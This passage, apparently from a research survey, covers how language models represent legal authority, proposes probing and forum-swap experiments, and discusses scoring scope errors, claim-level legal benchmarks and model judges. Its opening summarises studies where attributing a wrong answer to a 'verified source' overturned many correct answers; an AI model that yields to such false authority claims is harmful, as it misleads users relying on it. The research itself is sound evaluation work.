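A probe on that model's activations predicted which conflicting instruction the model would follow with 97% balanced accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style and arrangement of the prompts. Steering raised the model's compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts, but steering along the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it only to about 16%. The probe learned to predict which instruction the model would follow rather than which it should follow, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the system prompt as having a higher rank.

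Kumar and Chopra (2026) point out in *Authority Bias in Language Models* that following instructions and believing claims are separate problems. An AI agent could refuse a document's instruction to change its task and still believe the document's false description of that task. They found that attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models.

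Their experiments also suggest that models have more than one form of deference. In three open-weight models, removing a direction for trust in sources cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 points, while removing one for agreement with users cut it by at most 11. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction also cut agreement with wrong users by 37 points. If trust in a source and agreement with a user are partly separate, a model's representation of binding authority could be separate from both, and researchers would have to test for it directly.

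The closest probing study of legal knowledge is *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026), which looked for 26 fact patterns that matter in trade secret disputes, such as whether a company had taken security measures. Probes detected all 26 almost perfectly in three small models. A classifier that used only words and pairs of words did too, so the probes may have picked up the wording instead of the legal concept. None of the 26 patterns concerns the rank of a court or the status of a ruling, so the study doesn't test whether models encode a hierarchy of sources.

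Behavioral tests alone can't show whether models encode a hierarchy of sources either. Molfetta and colleagues conclude from their tests that models treat law as unstructured text rather than as binding precedent, but a model could represent a rule's legal status and still fail to use it.

### An experiment that would separate them

To tell authority from prestige, researchers need pairs of courts whose order of authority reverses with the forum, such as the Fourth and Sixth Circuits, or a state and a federal appeals court. For example, a state trial judge in Los Angeles deciding a question of California law must follow the California Court of Appeal but not the Ninth Circuit. The reverse is true for a federal trial judge in the same city deciding a question of federal law.

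Each prompt would name a forum, a legal question and an earlier ruling. The researchers would record the model's activations and train a probe to separate rulings that bind the forum from rulings that don't, using North Carolina as the forum. They would then test it on the same rulings with Ohio as the forum. The possible explanations predict different scores when the probe has to say which of the two circuits binds:

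| What the probe has found | North Carolina | Ohio | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority relative to the forum | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| A fixed ranking with the Fourth Circuit higher | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Nothing relevant | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A fixed ranking averages 50% on such a pair, whichever circuit it puts first, because it is right in one forum and wrong in the other.

A score of 0% in Ohio would be ambiguous, though, because a probe trained on only one forum could have learned the name "Fourth Circuit" even if the model also represented authority. A second version should train the probe on forums from several circuits and test it on forums from other circuits, much as Liao and Cao tested their probe on outlets absent from its training data.

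The probe might also learn which places go together, since "Fourth Circuit" and "North Carolina" often appear in the same documents. Some items should therefore pair a decision with a local court or judge it doesn't bind, because a probe that had learned only geography would get these wrong. For example, a Fourth Circuit decision doesn't bind North Carolina's state courts, and a federal trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another judge in the same courthouse.

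Familiarity is another possible explanation, because Dahl and colleagues found that models made the fewest errors about the highest courts, which are also the most widely discussed. Reversing the forum mostly controls for familiarity, since each circuit is binding in only one half of the test. To control for the rest, researchers could use a model with public training text, such as OLMo, count how often each court appears in that text, both alone and alongside each forum, and compare courts with similar counts. They could also describe the courts of an invented country, although this would test whether a model can work out authority from a description rather than whether it has learned any real system.

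If the probe passes, the researchers should change the activations and see whether the answers change. They could ask the model to decide a dispute on which the two circuits have opposite rules, so that its decision shows which precedent it applied. They would then swap the component that the probe reads between the North Carolina and Ohio versions of the prompt, at several layers, and do the same with random directions for comparison. If the model uses the probe's component to apply precedent, swapping it should make the model apply the other circuit's rule.

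Researchers could ask the model two further questions to check what the swap changed. If the model names the wrong state when asked where the court is, they have edited the court's location instead of its authority. If its answer about which circuit reasons more carefully changes, they have probably edited credibility. The best evidence for a representation of authority would be a swap that changes which precedent the model applies but leaves both answers unchanged. A failed probe would be less informative, because a simple classifier can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

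## How can these errors be scored?

To count scope errors, a grader has to compare the force and reach an answer claims for a source with the source's actual force and reach. Most benchmarks record neither. Taranukhin and Shwartz offer the most detailed proposal for recording both, in which each legal claim would be judged by its warrant. Their framework also covers many other errors, so a grader would still need to separate out the scope errors.

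### The warrant framework

Taranukhin and Shwartz write warrant as a relation W(*c*, *a*, *k*), where *c* is a claim, *a* is the authority offered for it, and *k* is the legal context. The context includes the jurisdiction, forum and date, whether the user is a lawyer, and the procedural posture (the stage the case has reached). It also includes the sources available to the AI system and the ranks a source can have in that legal system. If the answer offers no authority, the grader records its absence as *a*.

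A claim is warranted if its authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current on the date of the analysis and has the status that the answer gives it. Graders apply these five conditions only to "consequential" claims. A claim is consequential if whether it is true would plausibly affect what the user does or how they see their rights, deadlines or risks. "You have 30 days to appeal" counts, but "deadlines vary, so check the local rules" usually doesn't. Calling a source binding or overruled also counts if a legal conclusion depends on it.

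The framework distinguishes eight ways to fail:

| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Existence | The case, statute or quotation does not exist |
| Attribution | A real source does not support the claim |
| Authority status | The answer presents dicta, a dissent, a trial ruling or commentary as controlling law |
| Jurisdiction | The answer uses law from the wrong place, court system or agency |
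| Temporality | The rule is obsolete, overruled, on hold or not yet in force |
| Procedural posture | The answer ignores the stage of the case, the burden of proof or the remedy |
| False-premise compliance | The answer goes along with the user's mistaken assumption |
| Epistemic overreach | The answer is confident although authority is missing or divided, or key facts are unknown |

Most scope errors fall under authority status, jurisdiction or temporality. But the authority-status category covers only overstated authority, so there is no separate category for answers that present a binding ruling as optional, even though they fail the fifth condition.

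Graders don't assign these categories directly. They record facts about the source and the context, then choose one of seven labels for how well the source supports the claim:

| Support label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Direct | The source states the claim, and the facts meet its conditions |
| Inferential | The claim follows from the source through a definition, cross-reference or exception |
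| Partial | The source supports a narrower claim or only part of this one |
| Contradiction | The source refutes the claim |
| No address | The source is on topic but silent on the claim |
| Out of scope | The source does not apply because of its place, date, forum, posture or status |
| Unsettled | Valid authorities conflict, or none resolves the question |

A scope error could be labeled either "partial" or "out of scope". If an answer cites California's Civil Code for "US law gives landlords 21 days", "partial" fits because the statute supports a narrower claim. If the user lives in New York, "out of scope" fits too. Both labels also cover claims with other faults, so counting them would not give the number of scope errors.

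Graders separately score whether the system responded suitably. It can answer, narrow the question, ask for missing facts, warn, correct a false premise or abstain, and a good response may combine several of these. Graders compare what the system did with what the benchmark's makers wanted. On a high-risk question, a response that states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero for this part, whatever else it does well. If the system refuses to answer at all when it could have given a narrower reply, it gets limited credit.

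### A 30-day rule for someone who has 60 days

These scores differ for the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The system confirmed a 30-day deadline, citing Rule 4(a)(1)(A), but the user had 60 days.

The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) sets the 30-day limit "except as provided in" several other provisions, including the paragraph on federal agencies. If the court entered judgment on May 1, 2026, the user has until June 30 to appeal. A user who believed the answer and checked the date on June 10 might give up the appeal with 20 days left.

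| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the cited rule exist? | Yes |
| Is it about the right topic? | Yes |
| Does it support the sentence that cites it? | Partly |
| Does it apply to this user? | No |
| Did the system respond suitably? | No |

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that two Chinese and citation-based benchmarks would miss much of this error. LegalHalBench measures whether a cited statute is relevant, and this one is. CitaLaw measures whether a citation supports its sentence, and Rule 4(a)(1)(A) does set a 30-day deadline.

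A warranted answer would give the ordinary 30-day rule, explain the exception for federal agencies and cite the paragraph that contains the 60-day rule. If the opponent were a private company, the original "yes" would pass every check.

The example also shows that the error count depends on how graders divide an answer into claims. "Federal civil appeals are due within 30 days" is a scope error because an editor could keep the number and add the exception, while "You have 30 days" is false for this user. A benchmark needs a fixed rule for such cases, or two graders could agree about the law and still report different error rates.

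### What the pilot tested

Taranukhin and Shwartz tried their labels on six prompts. Two were about appeal deadlines, one with a federal agency as a party and one with a private company. The others asked:

- why Justice Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision, when she had joined the majority
- whether the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Court has overruled, still controls
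- whether a bankruptcy appeal deadline is "jurisdictional", which would require the court to dismiss a late appeal
- how long a tenant has to file a claim over broken heating, without saying where the tenant lives

For each prompt, the researchers wrote three answers by hand: one that applied a default rule, one that refused, and one that gave only what the law supported. The 18 answers contained 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. The published labels give these totals by answer:

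| Type of answer | No invented source | On topic | Fully supported | Warranted | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Narrowed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| All | 18 (100%) | 18 (100%) | 13 (72%) | 13 (72%) | 7 (39%) |

The paper calculates its own rates for support and warrant over the 42 pairs, so they have a different denominator.

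An answer can pass some checks and fail others. All 18 answers passed the existence and topic checks, but five lacked warrant. The refusals show why the framework needs a separate score for the response, since a system could get a perfect warrant score by never answering. The perfect existence score is partly uninformative because eight of the answers name no source.

The pilot is weaker evidence that scoring warrant catches errors an ordinary support check would miss. The five answers that failed on warrant are the same five that lacked full support, so a strict check of each sentence against its source would have caught them all. To separate the two measures, the pilot needed to include an answer whose source fully supports the sentence but lacks the status the answer gives it, such as an accurate quotation from a dissent presented as law.

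The pilot also cannot show how often real systems fail, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. They acknowledge this and propose testing 20 to 50 prompts on public systems, with two people labeling each answer. They also say their case would be weaker if warrant labels rarely changed the results of simpler metrics.

Only two of the five unwarranted answers are clear scope errors. The agency appeal answer overstated a rule's reach, and the *Casey* answer presented an overruled test as current law. The Ginsburg answer is false. The bankruptcy answer gave the deadline a legal effect that the cited rule doesn't establish. The heating answer gave a 30-day deadline with no state or source, so nobody can tell whether it came from a real rule. Counting all unwarranted answers would therefore overstate the number of scope errors.

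### A rate for scope errors alone

A simple rate can isolate them:

Scope error rate = (*O* + *U*) / *C*

*C* is the number of claims with correct content. *O* is the number of those that overstate their force or reach, and *U* is the number that understate it. If a claim overstates its reach but understates its force, graders can count it once, under the error more likely to harm the user.

The rates of overstatement and understatement should also be reported separately. *Typed Hallucination Auditing and Calibrated Multi-Agent Debate for Trustworthy Legal AI* (2026), which audits models on contracts, argues that an average error rate hides the direction of the errors. For example, a model that added "this may not apply to you" to every sentence would overstate less and understate more, but its combined rate might not change.

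Suppose a property manager asks about deposit rules in several states, and a model's answer contains these ten claims:

| Claim | Cited source | Source exists? | Content | Force and reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. California landlords have 21 days to return a home renter's deposit | California Civil Code, section 1950.5 | Yes | Right | Right |
| 2. They must itemize what they deduct from it | Same | Yes | Right | Right |
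| 3. Any US landlord who keeps a deposit in bad faith can owe twice its amount in damages | Same | Yes | Right | Reach overstated |
| 4. New York landlords have 14 days for homes that are not rent-stabilized | New York's deposit statute | Yes | Right | Right |
| 5. Any US landlord who misses the deadline must return the full deposit | Same | Yes | Right | Reach overstated |
| 6. Texas landlords have a custom of refunding deposits within 30 days | Texas Property Code, section 92.103 | Yes | Right | Force understated |
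| 7. Alabama landlords have 60 days | Alabama Code, section 35-9A-201 | Yes | Right | Right |
| 8. California's 21-day rule does not cover shops | California Deposit Fairness Act of 2011 | No | Right | Right |
| 9. Alabama has never changed its deadline | Alabama Code, section 35-9A-201 | Yes | Wrong | Not scored |
| 10. California first set a 21-day limit in October 2025 | California Civil Code, section 1950.5 | Yes | Wrong | Not scored |

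The three measures give very different impressions of this answer:

- **Plain accuracy** is 8/10, or 80%.
- **Citation existence** is 9/10, or 90%.
- **The scope error rate** is 3/8, or 37.5%, made up of 25% overstated and 12.5% understated.

The manager could safely rely on only four of the ten claims as written (1, 2, 4 and 7). If the model corrected the limits in claims 3, 5 and 6, the scope error rate would drop to zero, but the scores for accuracy and citation existence would stay the same.

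A model can lower the rate by getting more content wrong. If claims 3, 5 and 6 had been false altogether, they would have left the denominator and the rate would have been 0/5. Accuracy would have dropped to 50%, so the two figures need to appear together. Eight claims are also too few for a stable rate, so a benchmark should add up the claims from all its answers before dividing.

Some errors also matter more than others. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose giving each claim a weight *w* for its risk to the user:

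Weighted error = (sum of *w* for claims that are unsupported, overbroad or out of scope) / (sum of *w* for all consequential claims)

They define low, medium and high risk but let the people who build each benchmark choose the weights. If high-risk claims have a weight of 3 and low-risk claims a weight of 1, an answer with one unsupported deadline (high risk) and three sound background claims (low risk) has an error rate of 3/6, or 50%, instead of the unweighted 25%.

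### Checking claims against retrieved text

Claim-by-claim grading already exists in law, although without labels for force or reach. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) introduced ClaimRAG-Law, a set of 317 questions about the European Union's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. A program split 152 of the answers into 968 claims, and a legal expert judged 838 of them valid. The expert then found that the legal text supported 579 of the valid claims, contradicted 31 and did neither for 228.

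These three labels can't isolate scope errors. A claim that applies a Luxembourg rule to all of Europe would probably count as "neither", along with every other unsupported claim. If the search returned a repealed rule and the model repeated it accurately, the claim would count as supported. Only three of the 317 questions were specifically about jurisdiction or time.

Das and colleagues also compared an automatic checker built on GPT-4 with the expert's labels. Its F1 scores on supported claims were 79% for the GDPR and 86% for the civil code, but on contradictions they were only 4.4% and 28.1%. In the GDPR set, it found one of the seven real contradictions and raised about 37 false alarms. A checker can therefore agree with an expert on most claims and still be almost useless for finding a rare kind of error, and scope errors may well be rare.

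The researchers suggest that the systems they tested often over-generalized from relevant passages, which would be a sign of scope errors. But they base this on a metric that counts claims in a system's response that a relevant passage supports but the reference answer omits. For GPT-5 with keyword search, 47.5% of the claims about the GDPR were of this kind, and many may have been correct extra details.

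The choice between counting claims and counting answers can change which system looks better. In a follow-up, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), the same researchers counted any unsupported or contradicted claim as a hallucination. These are the GDPR results for three systems with keyword search:

| Model | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Answers with at least one |
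|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% |

GPT-4 scored better than Mixtral per claim but worse per answer, partly because longer answers have more chances to contain an error. A scope error rate per claim would likewise not show how many users received at least one misleading claim.

The follow-up also gives stricter rates that count only contradictions, but some of these are higher than the ordinary hallucination rates. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, 16.6% of answers contained a contradiction but only 8.3% contained any hallucination. That is impossible if every contradiction is also a hallucination, so the two rates probably come from comparing the claims with different texts.

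### How far do human graders agree?

Lawyers often disagree about how to mark an answer, though how much they disagree depends heavily on how the task is worded. Magesh and colleagues reached an agreement score (kappa) of 0.77 when classifying answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts judged whether each piece of technical documentation complied with the EU's AI Act. Their agreement was 0.651 on a similar scale, which the paper describes as too low for strong conclusions.

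In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers reached an agreement score of 0.88. They didn't need specialized legal training because they had the official answer and the relevant documents. Much of the disagreement elsewhere may therefore come from working out the law rather than from reading the answer being scored.

But reading for scope can also be difficult, as the annotators' low agreement in *WildSEEK* showed. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend reporting agreement separately for each part of the label. High overall agreement could come mostly from easy checks, such as whether a statute exists.

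### Can a model do the grading?

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to grade answers to 413 research questions written by practicing American lawyers. Each question has a checklist of about nine items on average, and an answer passes only if it meets every item and its cited sources pass a check. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available points but passed only 42.9% of the questions. A checklist like this can test for scope if it includes an item such as "limits the rule to California".

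Before using the judge, the researchers compared three candidate judges with three attorneys on 341 checklist items. The candidates matched the attorneys' majority verdict on 86.5% to 87.4% of items, while the attorneys' own rate was 83.4%. The researchers concluded that all three candidates exceeded the human baseline.

That comparison favors the judges. According to the notes on the results, the human figure measures agreement between pairs of attorneys, and a single attorney makes more mistakes than a majority of three. If attorneys make mistakes independently, 83.4% agreement implies that each is wrong about 9% of the time and the majority about 2%. A fourth attorney would then match the majority on about 89% of items, slightly more often than the judges did.

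Other studies found errors in both directions. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* was too strict. For 10.8% of all answers, it rejected what people accepted, and for only 0.9% it accepted what people rejected. It would therefore have measured accuracy at 62%, compared with 72% when people graded. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but underspecified, and rejecting them could be useful when the missing detail is the state. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was too generous when grading a Polish legal exam. The model praised the use of legal provisions in answers where the examining committee had found numerous legal and logical weaknesses.

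Average agreement can hide such problems because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, the judge's scores averaged within 0.01 points of the human mean, while the reviewers' highest and lowest scores for an answer differed by 23.9 points on average. One judge, GPT-5.4-mini, passed a test of whether it could replace a human expert in grading answers written by people, but failed on answers written by models, which are the ones a benchmark has to grade. *AppellateGen* (2026) reports correlations with experts of 0.45 to 0.77, but a judge that scored every answer two points too high would still correlate perfectly.

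Unsettled law also makes scoring harder. Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three trained examiners and 26 models score the same 15 Thai bar exam answers. All 29 agreed closely on ten. On the other five, one examiner read the grading rules differently from the other two, and none of the 26 models reproduced that examiner's reading. Researchers who use several such models as judges could mistake their agreement for settled law and penalize a model for correctly saying that the question is open.

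Model judges are most dependable on checks that have little bearing on scope, such as whether a cited case exists. Liu and colleagues report in *Legal Hallucination* that their best checking agent reliably found nonexistent cases but struggled with misrepresented content. Magesh and colleagues considered such tools unsuitable for checking themselves.

### Is expert labeling too expensive?

Lawyers may not be able to label enough claims to keep up with new models. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark with 250 prompts and 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and authorities would take 125 to 250 expert hours. That allows about five minutes per pair, which seems optimistic when somebody has to read the source and check its status. Each item in *Legal Research Bench* took about four attorney-hours to write and review, or 1,000 hours for 250 items.

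Every new system also needs new labels, because it writes new claims. If a system made ten claims in answer to each of the 250 prompts, labeling them at five minutes each would take about 208 hours. At that rate, labeling the claims of all 13 models that Drozdov and colleagues tested would take about 2,700 hours.

Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest several ways to reduce the work:

- **Start with narrow subjects**, such as federal appeal deadlines or state rules on housing repairs. These mostly have clear written rules, so the results would say little about whether models can tell a holding from dicta.
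- **Let models extract claims and propose labels**, and have lawyers confirm the high-risk ones. The paper concedes that automatic judges share the weaknesses they are testing for. Lawyers may also accept a proposed label too readily.
- **Record each source's rank, dates and later treatment once**, then reuse the record. Somebody has to keep it current, and the commercial citators that could supply the data often disagree.

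The reusable record is probably the most useful of these for scope errors. A lawyer has to decide what force and reach a source has, but only once for each source and date. Checking what force and reach a sentence attributes to the source has to be repeated for every answer, but trained non-lawyers or models could do most of that work. The low agreement in *WildSEEK* suggests that they would need detailed instructions.

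Researchers can also correct for a judge's mistakes if lawyers mark a sample by hand:

True rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of scope errors and wrongly flags 6% of sound claims. If it flags 9.7% of all claims, the true error rate is (9.7 − 6) / (80 − 6), or 5%. More than half of its flags would be false alarms, but the corrected rate would still be right.

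The accuracy of the correction depends on the sample's size and makeup. If 5% of claims contain scope errors, lawyers would have to mark 1,000 claims to find about 50, and the detection rate would be estimated from those 50. A judge may also catch one model's errors more reliably than another's, so the sample should include answers from every model in the comparison.

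## What does precedent doctrine suggest for the design of tests?

Judges often explain in writing why they must or need not follow an earlier ruling. Test designers can take a correct label from each explanation instead of working it out themselves. The doctrine of precedent also shows what a test item must specify to have a correct label, starting with which court will decide the question.

### One ruling in four courts

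In *Morris v. Ernst & Young* (August 2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a federal labor statute barred employers from requiring workers to bring every legal claim individually, in separate proceedings. Contracts that impose this requirement usually send each worker to arbitration, a private alternative to court.

A test could ask whether *Morris* binds a court on January 17, 2017, and name a different court each time:

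| Court deciding the question | Does *Morris* bind it? | Can it rule as *Morris* did? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trial court in northern California | Yes | It must |
| California state trial court in Los Angeles | No | No, because a California Supreme Court decision binds it |
| Second Circuit panel in New York | No | No, because the Second Circuit's own earlier decision binds it |
| US Supreme Court | No | Yes, if it agrees |

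The first label comes from *Coppernoll v. Hamcor, Inc.*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California with the same date as the items. The employer argued that the court should "ignore the Morris decision as wrongly decided". Judge William Alsup called it astonishing that anyone would ask this. The Supreme Court had just agreed to review *Morris*, but he wrote that *Morris* remained the law of the circuit unless the Court overturned it.

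Alexi's *Is Bishop's decision not binding on a state's interpretation of federal law* quotes a 1997 statement by the California Supreme Court that lower federal courts' interpretations of federal law don't bind state courts. A law firm's alert, *Ninth Circuit Rules Class Action Waivers in Arbitration Agreements Unenforceable*, applies this to *Morris*. California's courts instead had to follow the state supreme court's decision in *Iskanian v. CLS Transportation Los Angeles, LLC* (2014), which had upheld such waivers. A worker who had signed one could therefore bring a group claim in a federal court in Los Angeles but not in a state court there.

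Even federal judges can get the state court item wrong. In *Johnson v. Williams*, Justice Alito (2013) wrote for the US Supreme Court that federal appeals courts don't bind the California Supreme Court on federal constitutional questions. He was correcting the Ninth Circuit, which had apparently assumed that a state court that rejected such precedents would be disregarding the Constitution.

The Second Circuit's label comes from a September 2016 order, *Patterson v. Raymours Furniture Company, Inc.* (FindLaw). The judges wrote that they "might well be persuaded" by the Ninth Circuit if they were free to choose. But their own court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Sutherland v. Ernst & Young* (2013), and they had to follow that decision until the full court or the Supreme Court overruled it. The item is especially useful because it separates a ruling that convinces a court from one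 that binds it.

The last label follows because a lower court's decision never binds a higher one. The Supreme Court reversed *Morris* in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* in May 2018.

The table needs its third column because a court may or may not be free to follow a ruling that does not bind it. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Invalidates Arbitration Agreement* describes Ninth Circuit decisions as persuasive authority in California's state courts. That is generally right, but no Los Angeles trial judge could adopt the rule in *Morris*, however persuasive it was. A model that told a worker's lawyer only that *Morris* was persuasive would leave out the more important fact. A test should therefore cover both whether the ruling binds the court and whether the court may follow it.

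Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend similar swaps for checking existing systems. They would change the forum, jurisdiction or date while still showing the model the same source, and pair each prompt with a nearly identical one that differs in one legally important fact.

### What a ranking by prestige would get right

Suppose a model ranks courts by prestige and answers that a ruling binds every court below the one that issued it. It puts the US Supreme Court first, then the Second Circuit, the Ninth Circuit and finally trial courts. The table adds two items about *Sutherland* to the original four:

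| Earlier ruling | Court deciding | Correct label | Answer by prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Morris* (Ninth Circuit) | Federal trial court in California | Binding | Binding |
| *Morris* | California state trial court | Not binding | **Binding** |
| *Morris* | Second Circuit | Not binding | Not binding |
| *Morris* | US Supreme Court | Not binding | Not binding |
| *Sutherland* (Second Circuit) | Ninth Circuit | Not binding | **Binding** |
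| *Sutherland* | Federal trial court in California | Not binding | **Binding** |

The model gets three of the four *Morris* items right and fails only the state court item. It passes the Second Circuit item only because it happens to rank that circuit above the Ninth. As in the proposed probing experiment, a test needs items in both directions between the two circuits, because a model that ranks either one above the other will fail one of the items.

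A model that ranked all circuits equally would pass both but fail the last item, because it would place the Second Circuit above a trial court on the other side of the country.

### Courts with no order between them

Di Florio and colleagues define court rank as a strict partial order. No court is above itself, and if one court is above a second and the second is above a third, the first is above the third. The order is partial because some pairs of courts, such as the Ninth and Second Circuits, have no ranking. If a test item asks which of those two is higher, the gold label has to be "neither".

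A scoring method that compares only ranked pairs would miss this error. For example, the Supreme Court, the Ninth and Second Circuits, and one federal trial court in each circuit form ten pairs, of which six are ranked and four are not. A prestige ranking can order all six ranked pairs correctly, so it scores 100% if the test leaves out the other four. If the test includes them, the ranking scores 60%, because it places one court above the other even in the unranked pairs.

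Unranked pairs can also be too common. The Supreme Court, the 12 regional circuits and the 94 federal trial courts form 5,671 pairs, but only 200 are ranked. Of these, 106 include the Supreme Court and 94 match a trial court with its own circuit. If test designers drew pairs at random, a model could score about 96% by always answering "neither". They should instead draw similar numbers of ranked and unranked pairs.

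Rank and binding force also need separate test items. Di Florio and colleagues record them as two relations, because a court can't outrank itself but its decisions can bind it. A published decision by one Ninth Circuit panel binds later panels. According to Cal Blog of Appeal's *Stare Decisis*, a panel of the California Court of Appeal may depart from earlier decisions, even those by other panels in its own district. Asking whether an earlier panel binds a later one in each court would expose a model that applies the same rule to all appeals courts.

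This logic gives each pair of courts a single answer, but whether the US Supreme Court binds a state court depends on whether federal or state law is at issue. American items therefore need an extra field that states which law is at issue.

### The same words from a different court

Changing the forum tests whether a model treats a ruling's authority as relative to the forum. To test whether the model separates a ruling's force from its content, researchers should change the issuing court and keep the forum and the ruling's text fixed.

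For example, a ruling might say that federal wage law requires a delivery company to pay drivers for the time they spend waiting for orders. The question goes to a federal trial judge in northern California:

| Who issued the ruling | Must the judge follow it? |
|---|---|
| US Supreme Court majority | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, published opinion | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit, unpublished decision | No |
| Second Circuit, published opinion | No |
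| California Supreme Court | No, because the question is one of federal law |
| Another federal trial judge in the same district | No |

The two Ninth Circuit rows differ only in publication status, which determines a decision's force under the rules that Kozinski defended.

The test should use an invented ruling. If it used the question from *Morris*, a model might remember that the Second Circuit decided that question the other way and object to the premise instead of judging the ruling's force.

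Each version should also include a control question whose answer is the same across versions, such as what the company has to pay for. If a model describes the duty more narrowly when the ruling comes from a trial judge, it has changed the content to fit the source. Without the control question, a grader could mistake this change for a correct judgment of authority.

### Why metadata is not enough

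Test makers could generate all the items described so far from a table of courts, dates and publication status. They can't generate items about holdings and dicta this way, because both appear in the same opinion and share its metadata.

A model that treats footnotes as dicta would get *Sutherland* wrong. The Second Circuit dealt with the labor law question in that case in a brief footnote, and the workers in *Patterson* argued that the footnote did not bind later panels. The court disagreed, because both sides in *Sutherland* had argued the point at length and rejecting it was necessary to the judgment.

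A sample item could use two versions of an invented opinion, in both of which the court states in an identical footnote that employers may ban group claims. In one version, the worker's contract contains such a ban and the employer wins because of it, so the footnote is part of the holding. In the other, the contract contains no ban and the employer wins because the worker was paid correctly, so the footnote is dicta. The court, date and publication status stay the same, so the model has to read the rest of the opinion to tell whether the footnote is holding or dicta.

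Real opinions are harder to label because lawyers disagree about what they hold. Test designers can reduce the disagreement by using precedents whose holding a later court has identified, as *Patterson* did for *Sutherland*. Such precedents may be unusually clear or unusually disputed, so they are not a representative sample.

### Which events change a label?

A ruling's status can change after a lawyer writes the label and before somebody uses the test. De Martim argues that a rule's validity changes only through events that the legal system recognizes, such as a repeal or a binding decision. News coverage and declining use have no effect. A good test item should therefore include events that sound as if they end a ruling's force but don't.

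The Ninth Circuit's *In re Zermeno-Gomez* (2017) is one example. On May 31, 2017, the court restricted the shackling of defendants in court. About two weeks later, it postponed its mandate, the formal order that sends a case back to the lower court, so that the government could seek further review. Several federal trial judges in Arizona concluded that the decision did not yet bind them and refused to unshackle defendants. The Ninth Circuit held that this was clear error, because a published decision binds the circuit's trial courts even while the mandate is on hold.

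| Event after a published Ninth Circuit decision | Must the circuit's trial courts still follow it? |
|---|---|
| The losing side asks for further review | Yes |
| The Ninth Circuit postpones its mandate | Yes |
| The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case | Yes |
| The Ninth Circuit withdraws the decision | No |
| The Supreme Court reverses it | No |

The labels for both real decisions are now out of date. In May 2018, the Supreme Court reversed *Morris* and vacated the shackling decision as moot. An undated test item that labeled either decision binding would now mark a currently correct answer wrong.

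De Martim also distinguishes the time when a rule has legal effect from the time when an official system records it. Test makers could adapt this by giving each label two dates, the day the imagined court is deciding and the day a lawyer last checked the law. The second date shows when the label needs rechecking. For example, in the California Court of Appeal's *Correia v. Baker* (2019), the employer argued that *Iskanian* was no longer binding on a related question about group claims. Anyone using *Iskanian* in a test should recheck its label for that question after such a challenge.

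When the law changes, Taranukhin and Shwartz would keep the old item as a test of past law and add a new item to test current law.

When two decisions are dated very close together, the second court may have had no chance to read the first. Di Florio and colleagues suggest for this reason that decisions from the same day, or even the same week, be treated as simultaneous. Items that aren't meant to test this can avoid the problem by leaving a few months between the precedent and the new case.

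### When the right answer is "unsettled"

Some questions about authority have no agreed answer. In the United States, a special panel of three judges tries certain federal cases, including constitutional challenges to congressional district boundaries. The losing side can often appeal directly to the Supreme Court, bypassing the circuit court of appeals. *Vertical Stare Decisis and Three-Judge District Courts* (Morley, 2020) reports that courts and commentators disagree about whether circuit precedent binds these panels. Douglas and Solimine (2018) conclude that it doesn't formally bind them but will often be highly persuasive.

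An item could ask whether a published Ninth Circuit decision binds a three-judge federal district court in California. The gold label should be "unsettled", and a model should lose credit for a confident yes or no. It could still argue for one side, as Douglas and Solimine do, and keep full credit if it makes clear that others disagree. A matching item would ask the same question about an ordinary single-judge district court, where the answer is plainly yes. Without such pairs, a model could do well by calling everything unsettled.

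Whether a question is unsettled can also depend on the forum. *Patterson* describes the circuits as "irreconcilably split" over bans on group claims. In January 2017, the question was open for the US Supreme Court, but *Morris* had settled it for federal trial judges in California. A model that told a lawyer appearing before one of those judges only that "courts are divided" would describe the country accurately but understate the authority of *Morris* in the lawyer's case.

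### Which mistakes should cost more?

Imagine a benchmark that repeats the four-court family with 25 different Ninth Circuit rulings, for a total of 100 items. One model ranks by prestige, as before. Another answers "not binding" every time. Both score 75%, but they make opposite errors:

| Measure | Ranks by prestige | Always says "not binding" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Authority overstated, out of 75 non-binding items | 33% | 0% |
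| Authority understated, out of 25 binding items | 0% | 100% |
| Families with all four items right | 0% | 0% |

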